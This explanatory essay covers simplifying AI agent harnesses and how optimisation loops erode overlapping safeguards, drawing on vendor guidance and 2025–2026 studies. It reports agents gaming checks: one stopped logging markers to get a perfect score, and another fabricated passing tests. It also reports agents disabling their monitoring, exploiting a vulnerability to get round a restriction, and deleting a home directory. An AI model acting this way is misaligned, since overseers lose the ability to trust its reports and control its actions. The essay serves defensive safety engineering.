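Anthropic encourages developers who build their own agents to make similar cuts. *Prompting Claude Fable 5* suggests that improvements on this scale are a good occasion to re-evaluate which "instructions, tools, and guardrails are still needed". *Prompting Claude Opus 5* advises developers to remove instructions to verify, along with any separate verification steps in older harnesses, because the model checks its work without being told to. According to Anthropic, removing the instructions reduces waste "with no loss in quality".

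This advice doesn't carry over to every model. For long tasks with Fable 5, Anthropic recommends explicit self-checks and says that separate *subagents* (copies of the model that start with a fresh context) tend to do these checks better than the agent itself. The sample prompt for Opus 5 rules out using subagents to check the agent's own work. A developer who simplified a shared harness for Opus 5 could therefore remove a step that Anthropic recommends for Fable 5.

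A harness can also switch models automatically. For example, Anthropic suggests falling back to Opus 4.8 for requests that Fable 5's safety filters decline. If the fallback model is too old for the short prompt, the harness has to switch prompts as well. Otherwise, on the rare occasions when the fallback is used, a weaker model will run with instructions meant for a stronger one.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* also reports gains from shorter prompts. In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15 per cent and cut the amount of text the model processed by 41 to 66 per cent. OpenAI warns that results will vary and advises developers to start with a prompt that works, remove one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, and rerun the same tests. This makes it easier to find which removal caused a loss, but only if the tests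 can detect the loss.

### Task aids and safeguards

Most of the parts that Anthropic and OpenAI describe removing are *task aids*, which help the model finish its work. If a developer removes an aid that the model still needs, the model fails more tasks and its score drops, but removing a safeguard may leave the score unchanged.

| Part of the harness | Purpose | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|
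| Context resets | Task aid | Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 didn't need them |
| Maps and navigation tools for Pokémon | Task aid | Anthropic left them out for Fable 5 |
| Strict rules about comments in code | Task aid | Anthropic replaced them with one general line |
| Instructions to verify work | Both | Anthropic advises against them for Opus 5 and for them on long tasks with Fable 5 |
| Confirmation before destructive actions | Safeguard | Anthropic and OpenAI keep it in their sample prompts |
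| Credentials outside the agent's reach | Safeguard | Anthropic added this |

Verification belongs to both groups because a final check may find either a broken button or a script that is about to delete the wrong records. A quality measure will probably reflect the broken button, but it will reflect the script only if the test includes records that the agent could delete.

As models improve, agents need fewer task aids, but some safeguards can become less effective. Anthropic discovered this with its hosted service for running agents. At first, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials for other services. This exposed the credentials to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. To obtain them, the attacker only had to get Claude to read its own environment. The engineers moved the credentials out of reach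 rather than giving each one narrow permissions. Narrow permissions would have assumed that Claude couldn't do much with a limited credential, and Anthropic notes that Claude is becoming "increasingly smart".

A developer reviewing the harness should therefore ask both what it can stop doing and whether each safeguard relies on a weakness that the new model no longer has.

### A harm that occurs once in 10,000 tasks

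Suppose an agent deletes files it shouldn't in one task out of 10,000. The chance that a 500-task evaluation contains at least one case is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^500, or about 5 per cent. If removing an instruction made these deletions ten times as common, the evaluation would still have a 61 per cent chance of containing no cases. But an agent that carries out 100,000 tasks a day would make about 100 of these deletions a day instead of ten.

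Even if the harm occurred during the evaluation, the score might not reflect it. Coding evaluations typically run tests on the finished code. If the agent fixes the bug and also deletes an unrelated folder, those tests still pass. Many evaluations also run in a disposable container with no customer records, no payment tool and nobody to email, so some harms can't happen there.

Removing a safeguard may even improve the agent's evaluation score. In an unattended evaluation, an agent that stops to ask before deleting a branch gets no answer and fails the task. Without the instruction to ask, it deletes the branch and passes. If the developer looks only at the score, the instruction seems to hurt performance.

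A better test deliberately creates the situations the instruction is meant for. Suppose one task in 100 creates a risk that the agent will delete something it shouldn't, and that without the instruction it does so in 1 per cent of those tasks. That is again one harmful deletion in 10,000 tasks, so an evaluation of 500 ordinary tasks has about a 5 per cent chance of containing one. If all 500 tasks carry that risk, the chance rises to more than 99 per cent. Running these tasks with and without the instruction would show how much it helps, though the staged situations may differ from real ones.

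Anthropic tested an instruction for Fable 5 to check each claim in a progress report against the results of its tool calls. In these tests, the instruction nearly eliminated made-up reports, even on tasks designed to produce them. A single instruction can therefore make a large difference with a recent model, and an ordinary coding score might not have shown this effect.

### The case for fewer written rules

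Developers can't solve the problem by keeping every rule. Anthropic argues that each addition to the prompt uses up some of the model's limited attention, and rules can also contradict one another. In transcripts of its own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic found single requests that contained instructions both to add documentation as appropriate and not to add comments. Claude usually worked out what the user wanted, but resolving the conflict took effort.

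Wu told Willison that the team also found instructions that were right about 90 per cent of the time, but the model received them every time. One required Claude to verify every change to a user interface, even a quick correction to a few words of text.

OpenAI warns that repeating phrases such as "ask first" leads an agent to request approval for safe, expected actions. These needless interruptions are also a safety problem, because people may respond by switching off the safeguard. Willison, who worries a lot about prompt injection, admits that he mostly ran Claude Code with permission checks disabled and felt "incredibly guilty about it".

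Claude Code's *auto mode* is meant to avoid this. A second model reads each proposed action and the user's instructions, then decides whether to allow the action. If the user has said not to push code to GitHub, it should block the push. Anthropic tested auto mode with thousands of evaluations and hired outside testers to attack it. Wu acknowledged that it doesn't catch everything, but said it is much safer than the average human reviewer for the main risks. Testing a replacement like this before removing the original safeguard is far better than relying on a coding score.

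Stronger models also avoid some harms without being told to. In an OpenAI evaluation, GPT-6 Astra caused unintended outcomes, such as deleting data or sharing a dashboard too widely, 89 per cent less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, additional confirmation and automated review reduced them further for both models. Developers also tend to give better models more work. An agent that causes harm a ninth as often but does nine times as many tasks causes about the same amount of harm in total.

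The guidance on reducing needless stops still calls for a pause before serious actions. For Fable 5, Anthropic has a short instruction to pause only for destructive or irreversible actions, real changes of scope, or information that only the user has. OpenAI's compact policy for GPT-5.6 requires confirmation for destructive actions, purchases, changes to outside systems and major expansions of the task. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* puts more emphasis on finishing without asking, but its main sample still has the model stop before irreversible or destructive actions.

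Some of these exceptions have become narrower. The samples for GPT-6.2 don't mention purchases, and a model might treat a purchase as reversible because the shop offers refunds. OpenAI doesn't tell developers to replace the older policy with the new samples, but a developer who replaced it would lose the explicit rule on purchases.

Instructions to work independently can also have side effects. Fable 5.1 sometimes asked permission for steps that the user had already requested. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* supplies a prompt to prevent this and attributes much of its effect to the first sentence, which describes the agent as operating autonomously. The prompt still tells the model to stop before destructive actions, but Anthropic warns that it can also make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests, a useful habit that no rule protects.

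On balance, the evidence supports shortening most long prompts, but the same tests don't justify removing the rules about irreversible harm. OpenAI's policy on confirmation is a single sentence, so a developer can keep a rule like it and still remove most of the text.

### Putting efficiency before safeguards

Some developers don't follow even this limited advice. In interviews between February and May 2026, Lyu and colleagues found that teams were sometimes reluctant to add safeguards that might reduce performance. One interviewee said, "Everyone knows it is dangerous, but for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed". That team dealt with problems when they occurred.

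The interviewees described two serious incidents. In one, an agent in a live system met a restriction on broadcasting messages. It spent nearly an hour writing scripts, found a vulnerability and got around the restriction. In the other, an agent started several thousand subagents. Their context windows overflowed, they lost their instructions, and they deleted the user's home directory, where personal files are kept.

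A coding evaluation would probably not have predicted either case. Both also show that safeguards that work under normal conditions can fail in other situations. A capable agent may look for a way around a restriction if nothing else is stopping it from finishing, and a written rule has no effect once it has left the context window.

The study can't show how common such incidents are, because it relied on what people chose to tell the researchers, and 15 of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies. In its survey of 80 people who build such agents, 80.8 per cent considered it effective to enforce the most important limits outside the prompt, for instance by blocking certain tool calls, restricting permissions or requiring human approval. This was the third most highly rated of 12 practices. The ratings are the opinions of people with relevant experience and don't measure how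 much harm the limits prevent.

### Instructions, confirmations and structural limits

Suppose a developer gives an agent the `delete_file` function and wants to protect files outside the workspace. The developer could write a rule in the prompt, make the harness require the user's approval before each deletion, or rely on the guard in the function. The developer could also run the agent in a container that holds only the workspace. This is a *structural limit*, which makes the harmful action impossible regardless of the model's output.

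| Safeguard | When it acts | How it can fail unnoticed | How a simplifier could delete it by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | The model reads it on every task, but it matters only on a demand | It drops out of a long conversation, or a new model gives it less weight | By shortening the prompt |
| Confirmation prompt | Every time the agent calls a tool that needs approval | The user approves without reading, or the agent uses another tool | By merging tools, or by turning off interruptions |
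| Review by a second model | On each action that the harness sends to it | The reviewing model misjudges an action | By removing a model call that seems redundant |
| Structural limit | All the time | Somebody opens another route to the same resource | By merging the components that it keeps apart |

A written instruction takes the least work to add, but it is also the easiest safeguard to lose. A summary of a long conversation can omit it, just as one summary omitted Codex's file edits. In a prompt it supplies for such summaries, Anthropic asks the model to preserve the user's boundaries exactly. Changing the model can also alter how well an instruction works, even if the prompt stays the same.

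A written safeguard can also stop working when a developer moves it into a skill, because the model opens a skill only if it recognises that the task calls for it. This is fine for code review guidance, but a model that hasn't detected a danger is unlikely to open the file that warns about it. Rules about irreversible harm should therefore stay in the main prompt.

Anthropic recommends writing the reason next to a rule because Claude can generalise from an explanation. The reason also helps the next person who shortens the prompt. "Never run the migration script" looks like excessive caution, but "Never run the migration script, because it erased customer records in March" is much harder to delete by mistake. This matters more now that Claude Code has a command, `/doctor`, that helps users simplify their own instructions and skills. A developer should read the command's changes to safety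 rules line by line.

Confirmation prompts depend on the harness recognising the action. If an agent can delete files only through `delete_file`, the harness can easily ask the user first. If the agent also has a general command line, it can delete the same file with a command. Anthropic points out that a command line gives the harness only a string of text, while a dedicated tool gives it a specific action that it can block, record or show to the user. A developer who removes the dedicated tool as a duplicate may also remove the point at which the harness asks for confirmation.

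The Claude Code team has already replaced the agent's separate search tools with the command line. Wu told Willison that the team keeps a dedicated tool for editing files so that the harness can recognise each edit and ask for approval. She thought the team could probably remove it without harm for people who use auto mode. People who still approve edits by hand rely on the tool for those approval requests.

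An instruction in a prompt may need a technical limit to back it up. For example, Anthropic recommends a prompt that tells Claude to prepare payments but let a person release them, even if someone says they have already approved the payment. Anthropic also states that the prompt "guides Claude and doesn’t enforce anything". If an agent must never release payments, the developer should give it a tool that queues them and no tool that can move money. Then someone who later shortens the prompt can't accidentally give the agent the power to release payments.

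Enforcement in code isn't always absolute either. Claude Code lets users run a script that keeps the agent from finishing until a check passes. But according to Anthropic, if the script blocks the agent eight times in a row, Claude Code lets the agent finish anyway. This is a sensible way to avoid an endless loop when the check is about quality, but a developer who uses the script to prevent harm needs to know that Claude Code will eventually override it.

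In Anthropic's hosted service, the agent can use credentials but cannot read them. It sends a request to a *proxy*, a program that passes messages between two others. The proxy fetches the credential from a secure store and calls the outside service. Because the proxy handles everyday requests, work stops if it breaks and engineers soon find out, whereas they would get no such signal if a written rule against reading credentials failed.

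If a developer copies a credential into the agent's container to save time, the proxy no longer keeps that credential from the agent, yet every request still succeeds. The proxy also does not prevent the agent from misusing a service it is allowed to use. An agent that can delete records through the proxy may delete the wrong ones, so it still needs a confirmation step or a narrower set of permitted requests.

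Shortening the prompt can't remove this kind of limit, but redesigning the system can. Anthropic's original design put everything in one container, which made file edits direct and avoided having to design connections between components. By number of parts, it was more minimal than the later design, which separated the components. The separation also cut the typical delay before the first output by roughly 60 per cent, because sessions no longer had to wait for a container they might not need. An engineer who merged the components again would notice the slower start even if nobody remembered the security reason for separating them.

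Where a structural limit has no such everyday benefit, the developer needs to test it directly. The hourly script that checks the guard in `delete_file` could run inside the agent's container and also try to read a dummy credential. Unlike a coding evaluation, it would detect a lost boundary within an hour, even if no agent had tried to cross it.

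## How repeated optimisation removes overlapping safeguards

A developer who shortens a prompt by hand may do so once for each new model. An agent that edits its own harness can make dozens of changes without anyone reading them, with each change kept or discarded based on an automatic test. If several safeguards prevent the same harm, this process can delete them one after another while every test result still looks good.

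### Agents that edit their own harness

Such an agent leaves the model itself alone and improves its harness in a loop like this:

```python
def improve(harness, generations):
    for _ in range(generations):
        changed = propose_edit(harness)     # usually by a language model
        batch = draw_tasks()
        if gate(run(harness, batch), run(changed, batch)):
            harness = changed               # the edit stays
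    return harness
```

The acceptance gate compares the old and new harnesses on the same tasks. A debloater runs a similar loop but can only delete, while this loop can also add and reword.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with a looser test for accepting changes. Its coding agent read the logs of its own test runs, proposed a feature and added it to its own Python code. The system kept every version that still ran and could edit code, and built mostly on those with high scores. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50 per cent of the problems in a standard programming test, up from 20 per cent. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several related systems, including Gödel Agent, which rewrites its own code as it runs.

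### The Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in the agent's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In very long conversations, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without calling the tool. In one case, it reported that six tests had passed when none had run. To detect this, the harness put markers in its log at every real tool call, and a scoring program searched the model's text for imitations of them. Imitated markers lowered the score, which ran from 0 to 2.

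One version got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two changes. It had stopped logging the markers, although its instructions said not to change them, so the scoring program found none. The fault was still there. A comment in the new code said "Use structured format instead of text markers", so a reviewer could easily have mistaken the change for a cleanup.

The researchers had hidden the scoring program from the agent because they had found that this kind of cheating was more common when the agent could read it. But the code that wrote the markers was part of the harness, which the agent could edit. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that a gate the agent can loosen or delete is "another object of optimization", so it must be outside the part the agent can change. The missing markers suggest that the same applies to any logs the gate relies on.

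Agents can also weaken monitoring during ordinary work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, agents took routine coding instructions as permission to disable their monitoring.

### Two environments with four safeguards each

Removing the markers raised the score, but a safeguard can also disappear because removing it has almost no visible effect. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) studied this in two simulated environments.

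In AppWorld, an agent uses apps on behalf of a fictional person, and its notes contain login details. Some tasks set a trap by including another user's working credentials, which the task doesn't require, in the note for the relevant app. The agent does harm if it uses the other user's account for anything beyond logging in, or changes anything in it.

In OpsSim, the agent clears old entries from a simulated computer service. The trap is a note suggesting that the agent use administrator rights or a *wildcard*, a pattern that matches many entries at once. Following the suggestion would also delete an entry still in use.

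| Environment | Safeguard | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Owner label | Begins every note with the name of the user it belongs to |
| AppWorld | Credential check | Allows a noted credential only if it matches the requester's own |
| AppWorld | Account check | Has the agent confirm after login that the account is the requester's |
| AppWorld | General rule | Forbids using other people's credentials or acting on their accounts |
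| OpsSim | Scope rule | Limits the agent to entries covered by the request |
| OpsSim | Owner's consent | Has the agent ask the owner before it deletes anything |
| OpsSim | Limited rights | Allows administrator rights only after a permission error, and only for a specific entry |
| OpsSim | Dry run | Has the agent simulate a wildcard deletion first |

All eight are text that the agent reads, and none of them physically blocks an action. A program checked each run for harm, so the results don't depend on a model's judgement.

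So and colleagues measured harm under all 16 combinations of safeguards in each environment. The table shows how often agents misused credentials in AppWorld's trap tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was the study's main model, and Qwen3-30B is weaker.

| Other safeguards present | DeepSeek, with owner label | DeepSeek, without it | Qwen3-30B, with owner label | Qwen3-30B, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
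| All three | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 37% |
| Credential and account checks | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 30% |
| Credential check and general rule | 0% | 2.5% | 0% | 60% |
| Account check and general rule | 0% | 5.8% | 0% | 33% |
| Credential check | 0% | 0.8% | 13% | 60% |
| Account check | 0% | 42% | 13% | 40% |
| General rule | 0% | 17% | 10% | 47% |
| None | 0% | 69% | 13% | 60% |

### Masked deletion and margin

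The study counts a harness as protected if the agent does harm in at most 5 per cent of trap tasks. With DeepSeek, either the owner label or the credential check is enough on its own to meet that threshold. Deleting the owner label from the full set of safeguards raises the harm rate only from zero to 0.8 per cent, so the label looks useless. This is a *masked deletion*, the removal of a safeguard whose loss does not show because another safeguard still blocks the harm. Similarly, the Therac-20's fuses hid the fault in its software.

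The deletion does reduce the harness's *margin*, the smallest number of further safeguards whose removal would raise the harm above 5 per cent. The full set has a margin of two, because the harm exceeds that level only if both the owner label and the credential check are removed. Without the owner label, the margin is one. An unprotected harness has a margin of zero.

The full set's margin depends on a borderline result, since the harm without those two safeguards is 5.8 per cent. Part of that harm is recorded because the audit counts the account check itself as misuse if the agent has already logged in to the wrong account. If that step is excluded, the margin is three, but the study's conclusions don't change.

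Running a few trap tasks is unlikely to reveal a masked deletion. The new harness is still protected, so it causes harm that the old one did not in at most 5 per cent of trap tasks. The chance that four independent trap tasks all miss this is at least 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent. The chance of detecting it is therefore at most

```
1 − (1 − 0.05)^4 = 0.19
```

or 19 per cent. In AppWorld, masked deletions actually added harm in about 1.6 per cent of trap tasks, so an audit of four would detect one about 6 per cent of the time. A deletion that left the harness unprotected added harm in 42 per cent of them, and the same audit would detect it about 89 per cent of the time. The audit is therefore reasonably good at noticing the loss of the last effective safeguard, but not the losses that lead up to it.

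### Ten acceptance gates

So and colleagues ran 411 improvement loops, usually for eight generations. Each batch typically had 40 tasks, about four of them with a trap. In 393 loops, the researchers proposed deleting one of the remaining safeguards, chosen at random, in every generation and recorded whether the gate accepted the deletion. These loops show how gates respond to deletions, but not how often a real optimiser would propose them. In the other 18 loops, a language model rewrote the harness freely.

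| Gate | Accepts an edit if |
|---|---|
| Simple | The new harness solves more tasks in the batch |
| Split-half | It does no worse on either half of the batch and better on at least one |
| Significance test | It does better by more than chance would easily explain |
| Frozen text | It passes the simple gate after the system restores the old safety text |
| Partial batch audit | It passes the simple gate and shows no new harm in a fifth of the trap tasks |
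| Full batch audit | It passes the simple gate and shows no new harm in any of the trap tasks |
| Large audit | It passes the simple gate, then shows no new harm and stays protected in 120 further runs |
| One-removed audit | It passes the simple gate and stays protected with each safeguard removed in turn |
| Mixed | It passes the significance test if a model labels it as weakening a safeguard, or the simple gate otherwise |
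| Combined test | It passes the significance test and a statistical limit on added harm |

### Deletions that pass by chance

In AppWorld, deleting a safeguard barely changed how many tasks DeepSeek solved. The simple gate still accepted 48 per cent of the proposed deletions because an agent's results vary from run to run, so two equally good harnesses are equally likely to score higher on a given batch. In a separate calculation, the gate accepted about 40 per cent of edits that changed nothing.

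After eight generations, five of the six harnesses under this gate were unprotected, and four had no safeguards left. They did no better on new tasks without traps, solving 36 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the original harness.

The significance test accepted only 4 per cent of deletions, and all six of its harnesses stayed protected. The test counts only tasks on which the two versions have different results. If there are four such tasks and the new harness wins them all, the chance of that happening by luck is 1/16, or 6 per cent, and the test rejects the edit. If there are five and it wins them all, the chance is 1/32, or 3 per cent, and the test accepts the edit.

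The significance test that provides this protection also rejects most small improvements. When an edit truly raised success by 7.5 percentage points, the test accepted it only 8 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for the simple gate. The risk of a mistaken deletion also accumulates over generations. According to projections by So and colleagues, the test has a 19 per cent chance of leaving an AppWorld harness unprotected after 64 generations, and a 77 per cent chance after 200.

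### Deletions that raise the score

A significance test can show whether a gain is real, but deleting some safeguards really does raise the score. Asking an owner for consent takes a step, for example, so an agent with a limited number of steps may run out before it finishes. When DeepSeek had only three steps per task in OpsSim, it solved 30 per cent of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100 per cent with none. The significance test accepted 46 of the 92 planted deletions that had a clear gain of this kind, and nine of the other 292.

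Because safeguards reduce task success unusually sharply under a three-step limit, So and colleagues also ran OpsSim with four steps, where the safeguards did not reduce success. They then had the owner fail to answer on some tasks, which gradually increased how much asking for consent lowered success. When the reduction reached 15 percentage points, all six loops using the significance test lost protection with 40-task batches, but none did with 20-task batches.

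The larger batch did worse because it made the safeguard's effect on the score easier to detect. The new harness has to win at least five tasks without losing any. If the safeguard lowers the score by 15 points, removing it gives an average of three extra wins in a batch of 20 and six in a batch of 40. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least five extra wins is about 17 per cent with 20 tasks and 74 per cent with 40. Consent was the only safeguard that could protect DeepSeek without the others, so deleting it mattered far more than the score suggested.

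The smaller batch was also somewhat lucky, since the researchers' simulation had predicted that about two of the six harnesses would lose protection with 20-task batches. The general point still holds, because more data makes a test better at detecting whatever the score measures. Here the score penalised asking the owner but counted almost none of the harm that asking prevented. A larger evaluation, which developers usually treat as the safer choice, can therefore be more dangerous than a smaller one when a safeguard has a real drawback.

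With 120-task batches, the test lost five of six harnesses even when consent reduced performance by only 3 percentage points. This figure is less reliable because each batch came from a pool of 60 ordinary and 60 trap tasks, and many tasks appeared more than once. Counting each task once would have reversed four of the ten decisions to accept in the 120-task loops.

Before each round of experiments, So and colleagues recorded their predictions. Of 177 predictions, 113 held, 49 failed, nine partly held and six could not be scored. All seven predictions about batch size and the share of trap tasks held, which makes those results more convincing. The explanation based on chance deserves more caution, because they developed it after an earlier prediction about AppWorld failed. None of the failures reversed a main finding, but two of the gates that checked for harm protected less well than expected.

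### The same harness with a weaker model

In one AppWorld loop, a series of masked deletions left the final harness with one safeguard, the credential check. The loop's gate checked every trap task in the batch for new harm. It accepted the deletion of the account check, then the owner label, then the general rule. It rejected the next five proposals, all to delete the credential check.

With DeepSeek, that harness misused credentials in one run in 40 and still counted as protected. With Qwen3-30B, it misused them in 23 runs in 40. The original harness caused no misuse with either model.

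Qwen3-30B relied mainly on the owner label, which the loop had deleted because DeepSeek did not need it. Across the final harnesses, Qwen3-30B misused credentials in two of 200 runs when the label and at least one other safeguard remained, in nine of 40 with the label alone, and in 89 of 200 without the label. Two safeguards can therefore be interchangeable for one model but not for another.

The table compares five gates in AppWorld, with six loops each. The last two columns use new tasks.

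| Gate | Harnesses that lost protection | Average final margin | Misuse with Qwen3-30B | Ordinary tasks solved with DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 5 | 0.33 | 48% | 36% |
| Full batch audit | 1 | 0.83 | 40% | 41% |
| Large audit | 0 | 1.17 | 21% | 44% |
| One-removed audit | 0 | 1.33 | 4% | 37% |
| Significance test | 0 | 1.83 | 0.4% | 39% |

The large audit prevented every loss of protection under DeepSeek, but five of its six harnesses ended with a margin of one. In a version of OpsSim where only one safeguard blocked each trap, the same audit rejected all 23 harmful deletions that had passed the simple gate. A large audit can therefore detect the loss of a sole safeguard but is poor at protecting backups.

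A developer would be unlikely to replace DeepSeek with Qwen3-30B, which solved only about 5 per cent of the ordinary AppWorld tasks. The stronger models GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol are more plausible replacements. With these models, among harnesses that were still protected under DeepSeek, those from gates without a significance test caused only 2.5 percentage points more misuse than those from the gate with one, and the uncertainty range included zero.

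Deleting a safeguard can also go unnoticed when the model already does what the safeguard requires. In a simulated shop, So and colleagues removed the instruction to get confirmation before making changes, and DeepSeek still requested it before all 136 of them. Such an instruction is redundant only while the model behaves this way, so deleting it is most dangerous when a harness sometimes falls back to a cheaper or older model.

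### Rewording a check

When a model could rewrite the harness freely, it usually shortened the checks or made them conditional, and rarely deleted a whole safeguard. For example, the original account check applied after every login, but one rewrite applied it only when the agent had used a note "whose owner is uncertain or not clearly you", so the check depended on the agent already suspecting a problem. When the rewritten check was the only safeguard, the agent misused credentials in 63 per cent of trap tasks, compared with 38 per cent for the original wording.

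The gates accepted ten edits to safety text in these loops, and seven of them relaxed a check. On average, the ten edits raised success on new tasks by 7.5 percentage points. The researchers had asked the model to make the harness cheaper, which encourages such edits. Coding models create a similar problem when they remove validation while simplifying a program, but here the model was editing instructions instead of code.

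So and colleagues also ran GEPA, an existing tool that improves prompts automatically, three times on the AppWorld harness. GEPA received a score for task success and no request to cut costs. All three final harnesses kept the credential rules word for word, but two had a new template for the notes containing an instruction to log in with the stored credentials. One of these templates included the words "Use these exact credentials".

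DeepSeek still followed the rules and did no harm. With Qwen3-30B, the two harnesses misused credentials in two and five of 40 runs, compared with none of 80 for the original. These cases are too few to estimate how often GEPA causes such problems, but they show how a safeguard can lose its effect while its wording stays intact. A model that reviewed the edits for weakened safeguards did not flag the new template. It flagged 17 rewrites of the credential rules, but the researchers found that only two had relaxed a check.

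### Freezing safety text

The simplest remedy is to stop the optimiser from changing the safeguards. In four of the loops with free rewriting, the system restored the credential rules and owner labels before testing each edit. The final harnesses solved 72.5 per cent of new ordinary tasks, more than those from any other gate with free rewriting, so the optimiser could still improve other parts of the harness. They caused no harm with DeepSeek and misused credentials in about 2 per cent of runs with Qwen3-30B.

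In OpsSim with three steps, So and colleagues froze only the instruction to ask the owner. All six harnesses stayed protected while the loops deleted the burdensome safeguards around it. The harnesses solved 95 per cent of ordinary tasks, about 5 percentage points fewer than those from the simple gate. This loss is small, but the researchers already knew which safeguard mattered most for DeepSeek. With another model, they might have frozen the wrong one.

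Freezing a safeguard also doesn't prevent changes to the text around it. One final harness had gained a tip against spending steps on "extra profile/account checks", which discouraged the agent from following a frozen rule. GEPA's new note template could have had the same effect. A developer who freezes a rule should therefore also freeze, or at least review, every other instruction on the same subject.

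### Removing each safeguard in turn

The one-removed audit measures redundancy directly by removing one safeguard at a time from the prompt. It works like mutation testing, but counts harmful runs instead of failed tests. If a proposed harness has three safeguards, the audit creates three versions, each missing a different one. The harness passes only if all three versions still prevent the harm.

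In AppWorld, none of the six harnesses lost protection under this gate, while five did under the simple gate with the same sequence of proposals. Success on ordinary tasks was about the same. The gate ran 30 trap tasks for each version, for a total of 1,228 runs over the six loops after reusing earlier results. This took about as much computing as the large audit but left the harnesses with more safeguards.

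The audit reduced performance on ordinary tasks much more in OpsSim with three steps, where it kept three safeguards in every harness. The harnesses solved 65 per cent of these tasks, 35 percentage points fewer than under the simple gate. A developer would probably do better to give the agent a fourth step.

Thirty runs are also too few for a precise result. The audit accepts a version that does harm at most once in 30 runs. A version with a true harm rate of 10 per cent therefore has about an 18 per cent chance of passing (0.9³⁰ + 30 × 0.1 × 0.9²⁹). According to the study's more precise estimates, four of the gate's 22 decisions in AppWorld were mistaken acceptances.

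The audit can also miss changes in wording. In all three loops with free rewriting, it allowed a weaker version of the credential check because the other safeguards were enough to pass. It measures margin only for the model that runs it. When So and colleagues ran the audit with Qwen3-30B instead, it accepted no deletions, which kept the harness safe for the weaker model but ruled out this kind of simplification.

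The two remedies have different gaps, so it makes sense to combine them. A developer can freeze the rules about serious harm and run the one-removed audit on the final harness with every model that may use it, including the fallback. This takes less testing than auditing every edit, and it can detect harmful text elsewhere in the prompt. But both remedies have so far been tested on only two kinds of harm, with four safeguards each. A real harness may have dozens of overlapping rules, and developers would first have to work out which harms they prevent.

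### Skills that preserve unsafe behaviour

Repeated optimisation can also add unsafe behaviour. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write their own skills from past work. In their example, a user asks an agent to write a script that sends private settings files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard method. When somebody later asks only for the standard scripts, the agent opens the skill and sends the files again.

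The researchers tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for updating skills, all with the model MiniMax-M2.7. Each combination worked through 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Each sequence had nine malicious tasks and nine harmless ones, followed by three more harmless tasks in a new session, where only the skills carried over. All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, 19 opened one in the new session, and 15 did harm there.

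Practice on harmless tasks did little damage by itself. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1 to 1.5 per cent. But an agent that accepts work from many people can't assume every request is harmless. A gate based on usefulness would be a poor filter because updating skills helped agents complete more of the malicious work in 17 combinations, as well as more of the harmless work in 15.

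Mao and colleagues propose SafeEvolve, a system that reviews each skill when the agent writes it and removes the unsafe parts. It also tracks what happens when the agent uses a skill, and retires skills that lead to harm. In tests with the agent OpenClaw, SafeEvolve reduced the harm rate in the new session from 21.3 to 4.0 per cent, but the agent completed 41 per cent of the harmless work there, down from 53. With a second version, which checks that a repaired skill is still useful, the agent completed 52 per cent and the harm rate was 5.3 per cent.

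Much of the improvement may come from managing the skills more carefully, whatever criterion is used. A version with the same controls but no information about safety reduced harm to 8.0 per cent and completed 72 per cent of the harmless work. Adding the safety information halved the remaining harm but considerably reduced usefulness.

### Hazards that the tools don't report

A strict evidence requirement can also keep out a needed safeguard. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes a robot arm whose agent could add a fact to its harness only if a tool result supported it. This kept out guesses, but the tools reported only the position of the gripper's tip, so they gave no evidence that the back of one finger could touch the table first.

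All seven unsafe episodes in the final tests came from self-improved harnesses. The comparison is not quite fair, because agents with the original harness ran out of requests more often and so grasped fewer objects. In six of the seven, the agent lowered the tip to 12 millimetres above the table, which left the finger less than a millimetre of clearance. The gate would have allowed a non-numeric rule to stay higher, but no tool result showed how much higher was safe.
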